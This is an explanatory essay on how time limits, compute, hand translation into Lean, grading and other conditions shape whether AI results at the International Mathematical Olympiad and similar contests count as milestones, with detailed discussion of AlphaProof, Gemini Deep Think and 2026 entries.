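# When does an AI result count? Time, compute and assistance rules in judging AI achievements

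## What has to be settled before an AI result counts as an achievement?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often measure their systems against feats that people already respect, such as beating a chess champion, winning a programming contest or proving an open conjecture. A milestone is a stated achievement of this kind, whether or not an AI system has reached it. Most milestones carry conditions, which are rules about how the system must produce the result, such as within a time limit or without human help. If the conditions are vague, two people can agree that an output is correct and still disagree about whether the system reached the milestone.

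In July 2024, Google DeepMind ran its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students, and obtained complete proofs for four of the six problems. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both mathematicians and IMO gold medalists, marked the proofs under the contest's scoring rules and gave each one full marks. The total was 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) also reports two departures from the students' exam: people first translated the problems by hand into a formal mathematical language, and the systems took up to three days on problems that students get a few hours to solve.

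The proofs were sound, but observers disagreed about how much the departures detracted from the silver medal. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, called the next year's result "much more impressive", partly because it came within the allotted time and without manual translation. The research organisation Epoch AI did not find the extra days "particularly relevant", reasoning that engineers can usually speed up a method once it works.

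Arguments like this one mix up three questions: what the system produced, under what conditions it did so, and what the wording of the milestone required. It is easy to establish that the 2024 systems produced four complete proofs and solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The conditions are harder to establish, because outsiders depend on what the developer discloses. Besides the translation and the long running time, Google DeepMind disclosed that AlphaProof kept training during the contest on self-generated variations of the contest problems.

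"A silver medal at the IMO" has an official meaning that no machine can satisfy. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), a medal goes to a young person who has not yet finished school, belongs to a national team, works independently and has no computer in the room. Anyone who speaks of an AI medal has therefore changed the milestone by keeping only some of the contest's rules. Google DeepMind kept the problems and the marking but dropped the time limit. It did not hide this, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily assume that the time limit had applied.

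How to settle a dispute depends on which of these questions it is about. A competent marker can check whether a proof holds, and records of the run can show whether somebody helped the machine. If both sides know that somebody helped but disagree about whether the help matters, more evidence about the run will not resolve the dispute, because they disagree about what the milestone meant.

### The conditions

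Nine conditions come up repeatedly in disputes over AI results.

- Input: the problem may reach the system exactly as a human contestant would read it, or after people have rewritten it in a form that suits the machine.
- Time: wall-clock time runs on an ordinary clock from receiving the problem to submitting the answer, however many machines are working in between.
- Attempts: a system may give one answer, or it may produce many and submit the one that it or somebody else judges best, a practice called best-of-n.
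- Compute: this is the total amount of calculation that the system uses, which developers often report in machine-hours or dollars.
- Human action: any step that a person takes after the run starts, from a hint to a restart, is a human intervention if it can change the result.
- Surrounding software: a scaffold is the set of programs, prompts and tools around a model that direct its work, check it and call it repeatedly.
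- Kind of system: a milestone may demand a general-purpose model, or it may accept a program that its makers built for one sort of problem.
- Grader: a result is certified if the contest's own officials mark it, and self-graded if the developer marks it or picks the markers.
- Public access: outsiders can try a system for themselves only if its developer releases it, and many announced results come from unreleased models.

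Few milestones specify all nine conditions. When a milestone omits one, it can mean that anything is allowed or that the rule for humans applies by default, and an enthusiast and a sceptic can each choose the reading that suits them. Relaxing one condition can also make another easier to meet. Spreading a calculation over a thousand machines shortens the wall-clock time without reducing the total compute, so a milestone that limits only time favours whoever owns the most machines.

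### How the olympiad works

The IMO began in 1959. Each country may send up to six students, who compete as individuals, and 630 students from 110 countries took part in 2025, according to Marcus in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* Students sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, tables, calculators, computers or communication devices. The only outside help comes from the jury, to whom students may send written questions during the first half-hour of each paper.

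An IMO solution has to be a full proof written in ordinary language. Each of the six problems is worth up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but Epoch AI notes that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. Answers in some other contests, such as the American AIME, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a few lines of code can mark. IMO proofs need expert graders, so it matters who those experts are and who chose them.

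The leaders of a national team and coordinators from the host country assess the students' work independently, then agree on each score using a marking scheme that the jury of team leaders approved before the exam. If they cannot agree, the case goes to the chief coordinator and, if it is still unresolved, to the jury.

Medals depend on rank. The IMO normally limits them to half of the contestants and divides gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The jury decides the medals after the contest, and the cut-off varies with the difficulty of the paper. Gold required 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and, according to *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a post by the coding software company Cline, 29 again in 2026.

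These movements can decide whether a score earns gold. Epoch AI found that four complete solutions, worth 28 points, were enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 in 2024 and missed gold by one point. Epoch AI calls medals "a fickle metric" because the cut-off depends only on how well the students did, while some problems that are hard for students are easy for machines, and vice versa.

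### The record from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced the company's 2025 score in a statement that Willison reproduced. Wei said that OpenAI had tested an experimental model "under the same rules as human contestants", with no tools and no internet. Scientific American gave the same account of the test. Three former IMO medallists then graded the proofs. Two days later Google DeepMind announced an equal score for a version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer before it answers (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Both systems were large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and produce text in reply.

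In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported full marks. Huawei used a system called Celia. Xiaohongshu, a social-media company known in English as RedNote, used its model dots-note-3.0. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) covers the RedNote model. Most of what is known about the 2026 conditions comes from an Agence France-Presse report in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

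| Year and system | Score | Input | Running time | Grader | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 of 42 | Problems after hand translation into a formal language | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for the others | Gowers and Myers, under the IMO's scoring rules | None announced with the result |
| 2025: experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 of 42 | Official problem statements | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former IMO medallists | Unreleased in late 2025 |
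| 2025: Gemini Deep Think, advanced version (Google DeepMind) | 35 of 42 | Official problem statements | Within the 4.5-hour limit | IMO coordinators | Trusted testers first, then paying subscribers |
| 2026: Celia (Huawei) | 42 of 42 | Undisclosed form, supplied after the students' exam | Within a set limit of undisclosed length | IMO organisers, by RedNote's account of the procedure | Undisclosed |
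| 2026: dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 of 42 | Undisclosed form, supplied after the students' exam | Within a set limit of undisclosed length | IMO organisers, by RedNote's account | Contest version unreleased; related model public since August 2026 |

The entries on public access need some care, because the model available to the public may not be the full system that earned the score. The Independent reported in late 2025 that subscribers to Google's premium Ultra package could use DeepMind's model, while OpenAI had yet to release its own. RedNote promised to open-source dots-note-3.0 "in the near future", and on 14 August 2026 its laboratory published a downloadable model, which dots studio's *dots3-note-prev* describes as the first open-weight member of its family. However, van Weelie (2026) points out in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* that the perfect score belongs to a branch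 of the model working inside internal software, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. There is less information about Celia. 0dev's *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, a post on a minor website, describes it as an agent system that uses Huawei's open-source model openPangu 2.0 Pro. If so, outsiders can get the model, but not necessarily whatever Huawei built around it.

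Equal scores can also come from unequal conditions. Gemini Deep Think explored several lines of solution at once, and Luong and Lockhart add that the team gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included some general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. They do not say whether the model could consult the collection during the exam, which would break the rule against books if a student did it. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that his company's model used no tools and looked nothing up. Neither company published how much compute its model used to score 35 points. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the compute and any human involvement.

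Many results on the same problems were never officially marked. According to The Standard, Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 paper to four leading models and reported that each scored 42 points. Cline ran eight models on the paper and had other models mark the proofs blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 30, one point above the gold cut-off, for 12 cents. A milestone that requires certification excludes all of these results, but they are more useful than the official scores for judging what a member of the public could get a machine to do in the summer of 2026.

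### How a forecasting question resolves

Forecasters face the same difficulty with money or reputation at stake. In a forecasting question, people give probabilities or place bets on whether some event will happen by a given date. Whoever runs the question decides the official outcome, called the resolution, by applying resolution criteria published with the question. The resolution is usually yes or no, and sometimes void if the event never had a proper test. The written criteria apply even where they differ from what most forecasters had in mind. Suppose they require a gold-medal score in 2025, achieved from the official problem statements within the contest's time limit and marked by IMO coordinators. Gemini Deep Think's 35 points resolve the question as yes. OpenAI's 35 points would not have done so by themselves, but they would if the criteria had not required marking by IMO coordinators.

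Predictions that lack such a text can be hard to score. In an essay published before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of a gold medal if Google released a result for it. Google's announcement that July was about Gemini, so the prediction was neither right nor wrong. The essay also gave a 60% chance that at least one language model "gets 3 IMO problems, and thus either a bronze or silver medal". Two language models then solved five problems each. The prediction came true if "3" means "at least 3", but it failed if the bronze or silver medal was part of the claim, because both models reached gold. A betting market would have to settle which reading applies before paying out.

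### Fairness and information

People may insist on a condition to be fair to the human contestants, since a comparison with students means little if the machine took an easier exam. Or they may want to learn from the result what other tasks the system or its successors could manage. A stricter rule does not necessarily serve both aims.

An AI system may produce several solutions to a problem and submit only one. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl compared this to several students working separately, then meeting to pick the best solution and handing in only that. Riehl argued that human contestants' scores would probably rise too if they could do this, so the head-to-head comparison is not entirely fair. This seems right as a point about fairness. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considered a similar practice in which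 many copies of a model work in parallel. In *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), Mowshowitz saw nothing wrong with it, because machines can work that way on real tasks too. Allowing only one worker and one answer would therefore make the contest fairer to the students but make the score a worse guide to what the machine can do in use.

A result can also follow the students' rules closely and still reveal little. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* made this complaint about 2025. The five problems that AI systems solved were no harder than ones they could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. An exam with no problems of intermediate difficulty can't measure improvement in that range, however strictly everyone keeps to the time limit. Mowshowitz drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same scores, which he thought were very important because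 general-purpose language models had earned them without tools, whereas the previous year's systems were specialists. The two readings are partly compatible, since one concerns the difficulty of the problems and the other concerns the kind of system that solved them. The score of 35 out of 42 doesn't record either of these things.

Even full marks on a single hard problem can give a misleading picture of an AI's ability. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the 2024 olympiad, which only five students solved. The problem asked contestants to show that a function with one property must also have another. A human solver would build up general facts about such functions step by step. Epoch AI examined AlphaProof's proof and found that it applied the given property over and over, which amounted to a long case-by-case analysis. The organisers' guide for markers listed seven solutions, none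 of them like this. The proof was valid and deserved its 7 points under the olympiad's rules, but Epoch AI doubted that it reflected an ability of much use in research, where working through cases seldom gets far. That judgement rests partly on taste and on a guess about which problems will matter, but no marking scheme for students could have addressed whether the ability is useful in research.

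### Tao's altered olympiads

In July 2025, shortly after that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, an IMO gold medallist, wrote on the social network Mastodon that AI capability varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance a system receives and with how people report its results. He considered it tempting but wrong to treat capability as a single quantity, so that a given task either is or is not within reach. To illustrate this, Tao imagined versions of the human olympiad in which the team leader, often a professional mathematician, interferes in the exam, which leaders stay out of at the real contest. Mowshowitz quotes these versions in full.

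The leader could change the exam conditions in several ways. The leader might give the students days for each question, or keep the official time limit but put the students in an expensive, energy-intensive machine where they experience months or years. The leader might also rewrite the problems beforehand in a form the students find easier, or allow them calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks and the internet.

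Other changes affect who does the work. All six students might work on the same problem together and share partial progress and dead ends. The leader might nudge them toward promising approaches and step in when one of them has spent too long on a hopeless one. The leader might also control what the outside world sees, by submitting only the best of six solutions to each problem, or by withdrawing the team when none of the solutions is good enough, so that nobody learns it took part.

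In all of these versions the students still write the solutions, but Tao argued that a team that could not always reach bronze under standard conditions might reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones. The time machine is the clearest of the images because it separates elapsed time from the amount of thinking done. A developer who runs thousands of processors for an afternoon does something similar. The silent withdrawal leaves each individual performance unchanged and distorts only the set of performances the public sees. Epoch AI had the same worry when it remarked that Google might publish an AlphaProof score only if the score was impressive.

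Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons, whether between AI systems or between a system and the students, without a controlled test whose method the competing teams had not chosen. Tao also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the developer had not disclosed before the contest, and added that the remarks were not about any one company. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a grader at that year's olympiad, wanted an arbiter outside the AI companies to set and publish the conditions. The grader also wrote that the exam's content changes so much from year to year that an exact comparison with the previous year's systems is essentially impossible, a problem no arbiter could remove. The rise in scores from 28 to 35 to 42 therefore doesn't measure how much the systems improved, though few people would deny that they did.

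Mowshowitz accepted Tao's objections as valid but thought they changed little. He argued that 99.99% of high-school students would still almost always score zero if given nearly all of these advantages at once, excluding only proof assistants, internet searches and hints that give away the first point. On this view, the format matters for comparing strong systems with each other but hardly matters for judging whether machines have become good at mathematics.

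Nobody has run that experiment, and the percentage is a guess, but the point is plausible and does not contradict Tao. Tao's students have already won places on a national team and are close enough to the medal boundaries that extra time or a well-placed hint can raise them to a higher medal. Mowshowitz's students are so far below the boundaries that nothing on the list would help. The format matters more the closer a competitor is to a boundary, and the first systems to approach a milestone are usually close to it. The 2024 score was one point below the gold cut-off, and in 2025 both systems scored exactly the cut-off.

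## Does it count if people translate the problem for the machine first?

Students at the 2024 olympiad read their problems in ordinary language, which AlphaProof could not do. AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Before it could start, somebody had to rewrite the problems in Lean. When people do this work, it is called hand formalization.

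Once a problem is in Lean, nobody has to trust the machine's proof, because Lean checks every step. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the English problem. If the translation contains a mistake, the machine can end up with a valid proof of a different problem, which may be easier. A translator with some mathematical insight can also make the problem easier, even in a correct translation.

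### Why AlphaProof needed human translators

Google DeepMind had already built an automatic translator. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how a version of the company's Gemini model turned about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem, for AlphaProof to practise on. Wrong translations did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still learn from trying to prove or disprove them, but a proof of the wrong statement earns no marks in an exam.

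Before the contest, the translator correctly translated 60% of 50 IMO test problems on the first try. It managed 81% in algebra and 77% in number theory but only 33% in combinatorics, where a problem may describe a game or procedure that Lean has no ready-made definition for. For the contest, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean users draw on, lacked too many olympiad geometry concepts, so the geometry problem went to AlphaGeometry 2, which has its own formal language.

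Hubert and colleagues chose this procedure after consulting the two judges, Gowers and Myers, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems and much less about whether it could translate the problems into formal language.

### Leaving the answer blank

Many olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the exam says: find all positive integers n such that n + 2 divides n² + 10. In Lean, this could become:

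```
def answer : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem result :
    {n : ℕ | 0 < n ∧ (n + 2) ∣ (n ^ 2 + 10)} = answer := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces a set of whole numbers called `answer` but leaves its contents open with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for something missing. The theorem is that the numbers with the required property are exactly the members of `answer`. The second `sorry` stands in for the proof, so a solver has to supply both the set and the proof.

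A person might notice that n² + 10 equals (n + 2)(n − 2) + 14. So n + 2 divides n² + 10 only when it divides 14, which means n + 2 must be 1, 2, 7 or 14. The first two values would make n negative or zero, which leaves n = 5 and n = 12.

If the translator fills in the blank with `{5, 12}`, the solver no longer has to search for the answer, only to check that 5 and 12 work and prove that nothing else does. The answer also helps with that proof, because adding 2 to each number gives 7 and 14, which points towards the 14 that the whole argument depends on.

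Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, calls the version with the blank "standard mode" and the version with the answer "easy mode". In standard mode, a solver could define `answer` as the set of positive n for which n + 2 divides n² + 10. The theorem would then be only that a set equals itself, and Lean would accept the proof. Myers therefore wants a person to check every answer and reject any that just restates the question.

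AlphaProof's translators left the answers blank, so Google DeepMind used another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to generate 500 candidate answers for each problem that needed one. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. Hubert and colleagues report that it eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6, the hardest on the exam. If a translator had written in the right answer to Problem 6, the system would have had much less work to do.

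Easy mode was nevertheless common in the tests that developers used to compare Lean systems. Oktai Tatanov, a newcomer to Lean, pointed this out in July 2025 in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, a discussion that Myers (2025) started. PutnamBench, a collection of university-level contest problems in Lean, had one leaderboard for systems that received the answers and another for systems that did not, and the second was empty. Jason Rute replied that another benchmark, CombiBench, left the answers blank and had results. A high score in easy mode would have been a poor guide to performance at that month's olympiad, where all five non-geometry problems asked for an answer.

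### Smaller hints

Problem 5 of the 2024 olympiad is about a snail crossing a board with 2024 rows, 2023 columns and 2022 hidden monsters. The snail discovers a monster only by running into it, and contestants must find the number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. Myers published a Lean solution that states the problem for N monsters, N + 1 columns and N + 2 rows. In *Suggested formalization conventions* (2025), a discussion that Myers opened on the Lean users' forum, Marcelo Fornet warned that a general statement could be a big hint. A solver can infer from it that no special property of 2024 matters, and may then try a proof that works up from small boards. Myers agreed that a problem set as a challenge should keep its original numbers.

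Translators can also help the machine through their choice of definitions. Some combinatorics problems are easier once the solver sees them as questions about a graph, meaning a set of points with lines joining some of them. Myers would let translators use Lean's graph definitions only if the problem mentions graphs or is plainly about them under another name. Otherwise the translator has supplied the idea of using a graph. Ralph Furman similarly asked whether Problem 1 of 2025, which concerns lines in the plane, would be easier for a machine if it were written with whole numbers instead of real coordinates.

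Translators sometimes drop a condition. Problem 5 of 2020 describes a deck of cards with a positive integer on each. The average of any pair of cards equals the geometric mean (the kth root of the product of k numbers) of some collection of one or more cards. Myers compared two Lean versions and found that the one in Compfiles, a public collection, omitted the conditions that a pair consists of two different cards and that the collection isn't empty. The omissions were harmless in this case. If a card is paired with itself, the average is the card's own number, which is also the geometric mean of that card alone, so allowing such pairs adds no new requirement. The maintainer, David Renshaw, corrected the file anyway.

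A missing word can do much more damage. Problem 5 of the 1971 IMO asked for a proof that a certain non-empty finite set exists. The retyped version on the IMO's website omits "non-empty", so the empty set is a trivial solution. A translator who trusted the website would have let the machine earn seven points without solving the intended problem.

The snail problem could become trivial in the same way. If the Lean definition of a strategy let the snail's route depend on monsters it had not yet met, the snail would need only one attempt. The board has more columns than monsters, so a snail that knew where the monsters were could walk straight down an empty column.

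Errors like these are common enough that Hubert and colleagues had to correct miniF2F, a widely used benchmark, before testing AlphaProof on it. Some of the benchmark's statements were false, and others contained contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable.

### One translation for everybody

Each of these choices is small, but a team that translates problems for its own machine has a stake in them. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, raised this worry in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), a discussion that Jiang started. He pointed out that a team could choose how to formalize a problem and might privately try several versions until its machine made progress on one.

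Myers had proposed a remedy that January. Every entrant in a given year would receive the same Lean version, written independently of the developers and according to conventions agreed in advance. It would follow the English wording given to contestants and ask for everything they had to find or prove. It would contain no explanatory comments, because a student who receives the paper in more than one language gets no notes on how the versions correspond.

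The proposal seems practical. Myers chaired the committee that selected problems for the 2024 olympiad and had put all the non-geometry problems on its shortlist into Lean before the contest. But Myers acknowledges that a very literal translation can be awkward to work with in Lean, so the translator must sometimes depart from the English. Myers also accepts that a research assistant should cope with problems stated in any style. Giving every entrant the same Lean version makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how a system would handle a mathematician's own untidy Lean.

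Google's *formal-imo*, a collection of olympiad problems in Lean, follows different conventions. It includes the answers, marked with a tag, and turns any special definitions in a problem into assumptions of a single theorem. Myers prefers to state such definitions separately, as Lean users normally do.

Google DeepMind's single-theorem format may have made one 2024 problem harder to translate. Hubert and colleagues report that experts tried and failed to formalize the snail problem on the first day. Myers attributes the delay to the format and considers the problem quite straightforward to translate with separate definitions. If Myers is right, much of the difficulty came from AlphaProof's input requirements and little from the problem itself, so the delay is weaker evidence that translating can be hard mathematical work.

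### Who translated for the later systems?

At the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI's model and Gemini Deep Think worked from the official English statements, so nobody had to translate the problems for them. Other companies' entries still used Lean.

Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, used its Aristotle system to obtain Lean proofs for four problems and a machine-checked solution to the geometry problem. *Aristotle* (2025) states that the only formalization people did was to translate each problem statement by hand. The system itself wrote the Lean statements of the many lemmas, or intermediate results, that it used.

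Harmonic's chief executive explained in *Harmonic* (2025), a discussion begun by Meiburg, that a separate system proposed each answer, which was then included in the statement given to the prover. The prover therefore worked in easy mode, but the combined system still had to find the answers itself, provided that people only copied them into the statements. Emily Riehl asked whether the separate system had written the complete Lean file or had only supplied a number for people to insert.

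ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, entered Seed-Prover. Its research group, ByteDance Seed (2025), reported an IMO-certified score of 30 points, with four problems solved and partial credit for a fifth. For the geometry problem, *Seed-Prover* (2025) mentions a "human-provided problem formulation". Myers asked ByteDance and Harmonic why they had prepared their own Lean statements instead of having the IMO provide them.

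Accounts differ on whether the IMO would have supplied an official Lean translation of the problems. Buzzard emailed the organisers well before the contest to suggest one and received no reply. Harmonic's chief executive said that there were no official Lean statements because there was no official AI competition. Myers believed that the IMO had been ready to supply them. The Chief Coordinator had asked Myers about it at the start of the olympiad. A few days later, the organisers concluded that all the AI companies wanted the problems only in English.

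Both sides agree that no official version came out, but they disagree about why. Myers's account comes from someone close to the organisers, but it doesn't establish that Harmonic itself ever received an offer. Myers published an unofficial set of Lean statements during the contest. In Myers's view, companies that reported Lean results without sharing a common version had "earned criticism for evading comparability".

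That December a newer company, Axiom, ran its AxiomProver system on the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the system solved eight of the twelve problems in Lean by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days. One problem involved the centre of the circle through a triangle's corners, and the system solved it in Lean without a separate geometry program.

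The best available description of AxiomProver's input comes from a personal website. Wal.sh's *AxiomProver* (2026) lists natural-language problems as the input and translation into Lean as the system's own first step. If the Putnam run worked the same way, people did not translate the problems. A personal website is weak evidence for a point that matters so much to the comparison with AlphaProof and Aristotle.

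### Is translation clerical work?

Hubert and colleagues compare hand formalization to the olympiad's practice of giving students the problems in their own language. The comparison is fair up to a point. Translating a problem into Lean forces the translator to settle what a word like "pair" or "strategy" means, but students can also ask the jury what a word means, and they earn no marks for knowing that a pair of cards means two different cards. The comparison is weaker when it comes to who translates and for whom, because speakers of a language normally all get the same version, whereas AlphaProof's translators worked for the company whose system was being tested.

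A side experiment at the 2024 contest supports the clerical view. Google DeepMind also ran its automatic translator on the problems, and it correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, exactly the three that AlphaProof solved. A machine could therefore have done the experts' work on those problems. The two combinatorics problems, where a human translator was most needed, added nothing to the score.

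The experiment doesn't show that human translators were unnecessary. Problems 1 and 6 were algebra and Problem 2 was number theory. At the success rates measured before the contest, and assuming independent errors, the automatic translator had about an even chance of getting all three right on the first try (0.813 × 0.813 × 0.769 ≈ 0.51). Its chance of getting all five non-geometry problems right was about one in eighteen. These rates come from a small sample, but they suggest that a fully automatic entry in 2024 would have needed some luck, because Lean would accept a valid proof even if the problem had been mistranslated.

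Later progress in automatic translation is easy to overrate for the same reason. The *Aristotle* paper acknowledges that the system's translations of its own lemmas often contained errors. But a badly translated lemma is at worst useless, since Lean still checks the final proof against the main statement. Lean's check would not catch an error in the main statement itself, and Harmonic still had people translate that statement a year after AlphaProof.

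If a system translates the main statement into Lean itself, people can check the translation against the English after the run instead of writing it beforehand, so the objection that they helped the system no longer applies. AxiomProver appears to work this way. For systems that still depend on hand translation, Myers suggested running the same system on the developer's statements and on independently written ones to see how much the score changes. A large gap would mean that the translators had done part of the solving.

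Until someone publishes such a comparison, the 2024 result is best described as four problems solved after people translated them. I would count that as mathematics done by the machine, but it doesn't meet a milestone that requires the official English text as input. It could meet one that specifies formal input, such as the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal for testing AI on olympiad problems.

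Hand translation also affects reported speeds. Google DeepMind said AlphaGeometry 2 solved the 2024 geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formalization, and *Seed-Prover* gives a time of 2 seconds for the 2025 problem, counted from the same point. Neither figure includes the time people spent translating.

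## Does it count if the machine takes longer than the human contestants?

In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems, but only the geometry problem took minutes. Hubert and colleagues report that each of the other three took two to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Under the students' time limit, the systems would have scored 7 points instead of 28.

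That figure is a little unfair to Google DeepMind, which had not set itself such a deadline. A team working to one could have used more machines or a faster method. Whether that would have improved the score depends on what AlphaProof was doing during those days.

### Where the days went

The simpler of AlphaProof's two ways to attack a problem is a tree search. A neural network suggests next steps for an unfinished Lean proof, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the search follows the most promising branches. With more time, the search can follow more branches, but the network stays the same. Hubert and colleagues tried this on 258 past olympiad problems. With an average of two minutes per problem on one TPU, Google's specialised AI chip, the search solved 33.2% of them. With twelve hours, or 360 times as long, it solved 43.7%.

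For harder problems AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, which changes the network itself. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and "test time" means that the training happens after the exam problem has arrived. It works like this:

1. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem, using examples from a set of 791 problem-and-variant pairs as a guide. Some variants are simpler cases, while others are generalisations, analogies or intermediate results that might help. A separate program makes more by systematically altering the assumptions or the conclusion.
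2. The system throws out any variant that is not valid Lean and uses promising ones as seeds for further variants, over as many as 15 rounds. Each problem ends up with hundreds of thousands of them.
3. A copy of the trained network tries to prove or disprove the variants, with the original problem mixed in among them.
4. The network trains on the successful attempts and ignores the failures. The improved network then makes the next attempts.
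5. The system keeps returning to the original problem and stops once Lean accepts a proof of it.

The earlier example asked when n + 2 divides n² + 10. A variant might replace the 10 with a 5, or ask only for a proof that n + 2 must divide 14. A network that has learned to handle many such variants may then be able to find the full proof.

On the same 258 problems, this method solved 53.9% with an average of 50 TPU-days per problem and 58.3% with 500. A TPU-day is one chip running for one day. The extra days therefore produced a gain that a longer search had not.

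Hubert and colleagues compare the method to the advice of the mathematician George Pólya, whose *How to Solve It* recommends working on a related, easier problem first. Students do this too, but they have to fit it into the exam session. The comparison helps to answer the suspicion that the machine was studying while the students were being tested. Google DeepMind had halted AlphaProof's general training and frozen its settings before the problems came out, and the system then learned from material that machines had generated from the problems themselves. This is closer to working on scrap paper than to consulting a textbook, though no student could do that much working in the time allowed.

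### Why a clock is a weak limit for a machine

Suppose a calculation takes 72 hours on one computing unit. If the work divides perfectly, 16 units finish it in 72 / 16 = 4.5 hours, the length of an olympiad session. The total work and the proof are the same, but only the run on 16 units meets the time limit.

Work rarely divides perfectly, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. If s hours of the 72 have to run in sequence, then n units need

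```
T = s + (72 − s) / n
```

hours. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With a tenth of the work in sequence, s is 7.2 and sixteen units take 7.2 + 64.8 / 16 = 11.25 hours. No number of units can bring the time below 7.2 hours, so this calculation can never fit into the session. With a twentieth in sequence, s is 3.6 and the calculation does fit, but it needs 76 units instead of 16, and 75 of them stand idle for the first 3.6 hours.

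AlphaProof's attempts on different variants are independent, so thousands of chips can make them at once. The learning is harder to divide, because an attempt can benefit from an improvement to the network only after the attempts that produced the improvement have finished. The rounds of variants are also harder to divide, because each round grows out of the last. If all the work divided perfectly, the budget of 500 TPU-days would fit into four and a half hours on about 2,700 chips. Hubert and colleagues don't say how many chips ran during the contest, so an outsider can't tell how close the 2024 systems came to the students' time limit, or whether they could have met it.

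A developer can also do more of the work before the clock starts. As AlphaProof's main training went on, it needed far less search to solve the same share of problems. The final version solved about 30% of the past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem, and earlier versions could not reach that rate with vastly more. A time limit that begins when the problem arrives excludes this training, just as it excludes a student's years of practice. The rule is even-handed in that respect, but elapsed time measures only the last part of the effort.

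### A test of public models in 2026

By July 2026 some publicly available models could finish within the time limit. Deedy Das's unofficial test on that year's olympiad problems, in which every model reportedly scored 42, produced running times for three of the models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 2.5 hours in total and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 3.8. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took 17.4 hours, including 491 minutes on Problem 3.

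The first two totals are shorter than a single session, so both models would have finished in time no matter how their hours were split between the two days. Kimi K3 exceeded the limit however the limit is interpreted. Even if three copies of the model had worked in parallel, one on each of the day's problems, each would have had 270 minutes, and Problem 3 alone took nearly twice that.

On hardware twice as fast, Kimi K3's total time would fall to 8.7 hours, just under the students' nine. But Problem 3 would still take about 245 of the first day's 270 minutes, leaving about 25 minutes for Problems 1 and 2 if the model had to work on one problem at a time. If it could work on all three at once, it would only need to finish each one within the session. The result could therefore depend on whether copies of the model may work on different problems in parallel, which a limit of "four and a half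 hours" does not specify.

Nobody from the olympiad marked these proofs, so the scores may be less reliable than the times. In Cline's separate test, which AI models graded, GPT-5.6 Sol again scored 42 points and Claude Fable 5 scored 41. Kimi K3 scored only 35, even taking its best score on each problem from several attempts. It got full marks on Problem 3 and lost its points on Problems 2 and 6. The gap could come from the graders, the surrounding software or the time allowed, and Cline's table of results lists prices but not running times. It would be a mistake to combine the 42 from one test with the speed or cost from another.

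### Limits on speed

Time limits keep a machine from taking too long, but in real-time games people more often complain that the machine acts too fast. In the strategy game StarCraft II, players build armies and fight without taking turns, so giving more useful orders per second is an advantage that has little to do with strategy.

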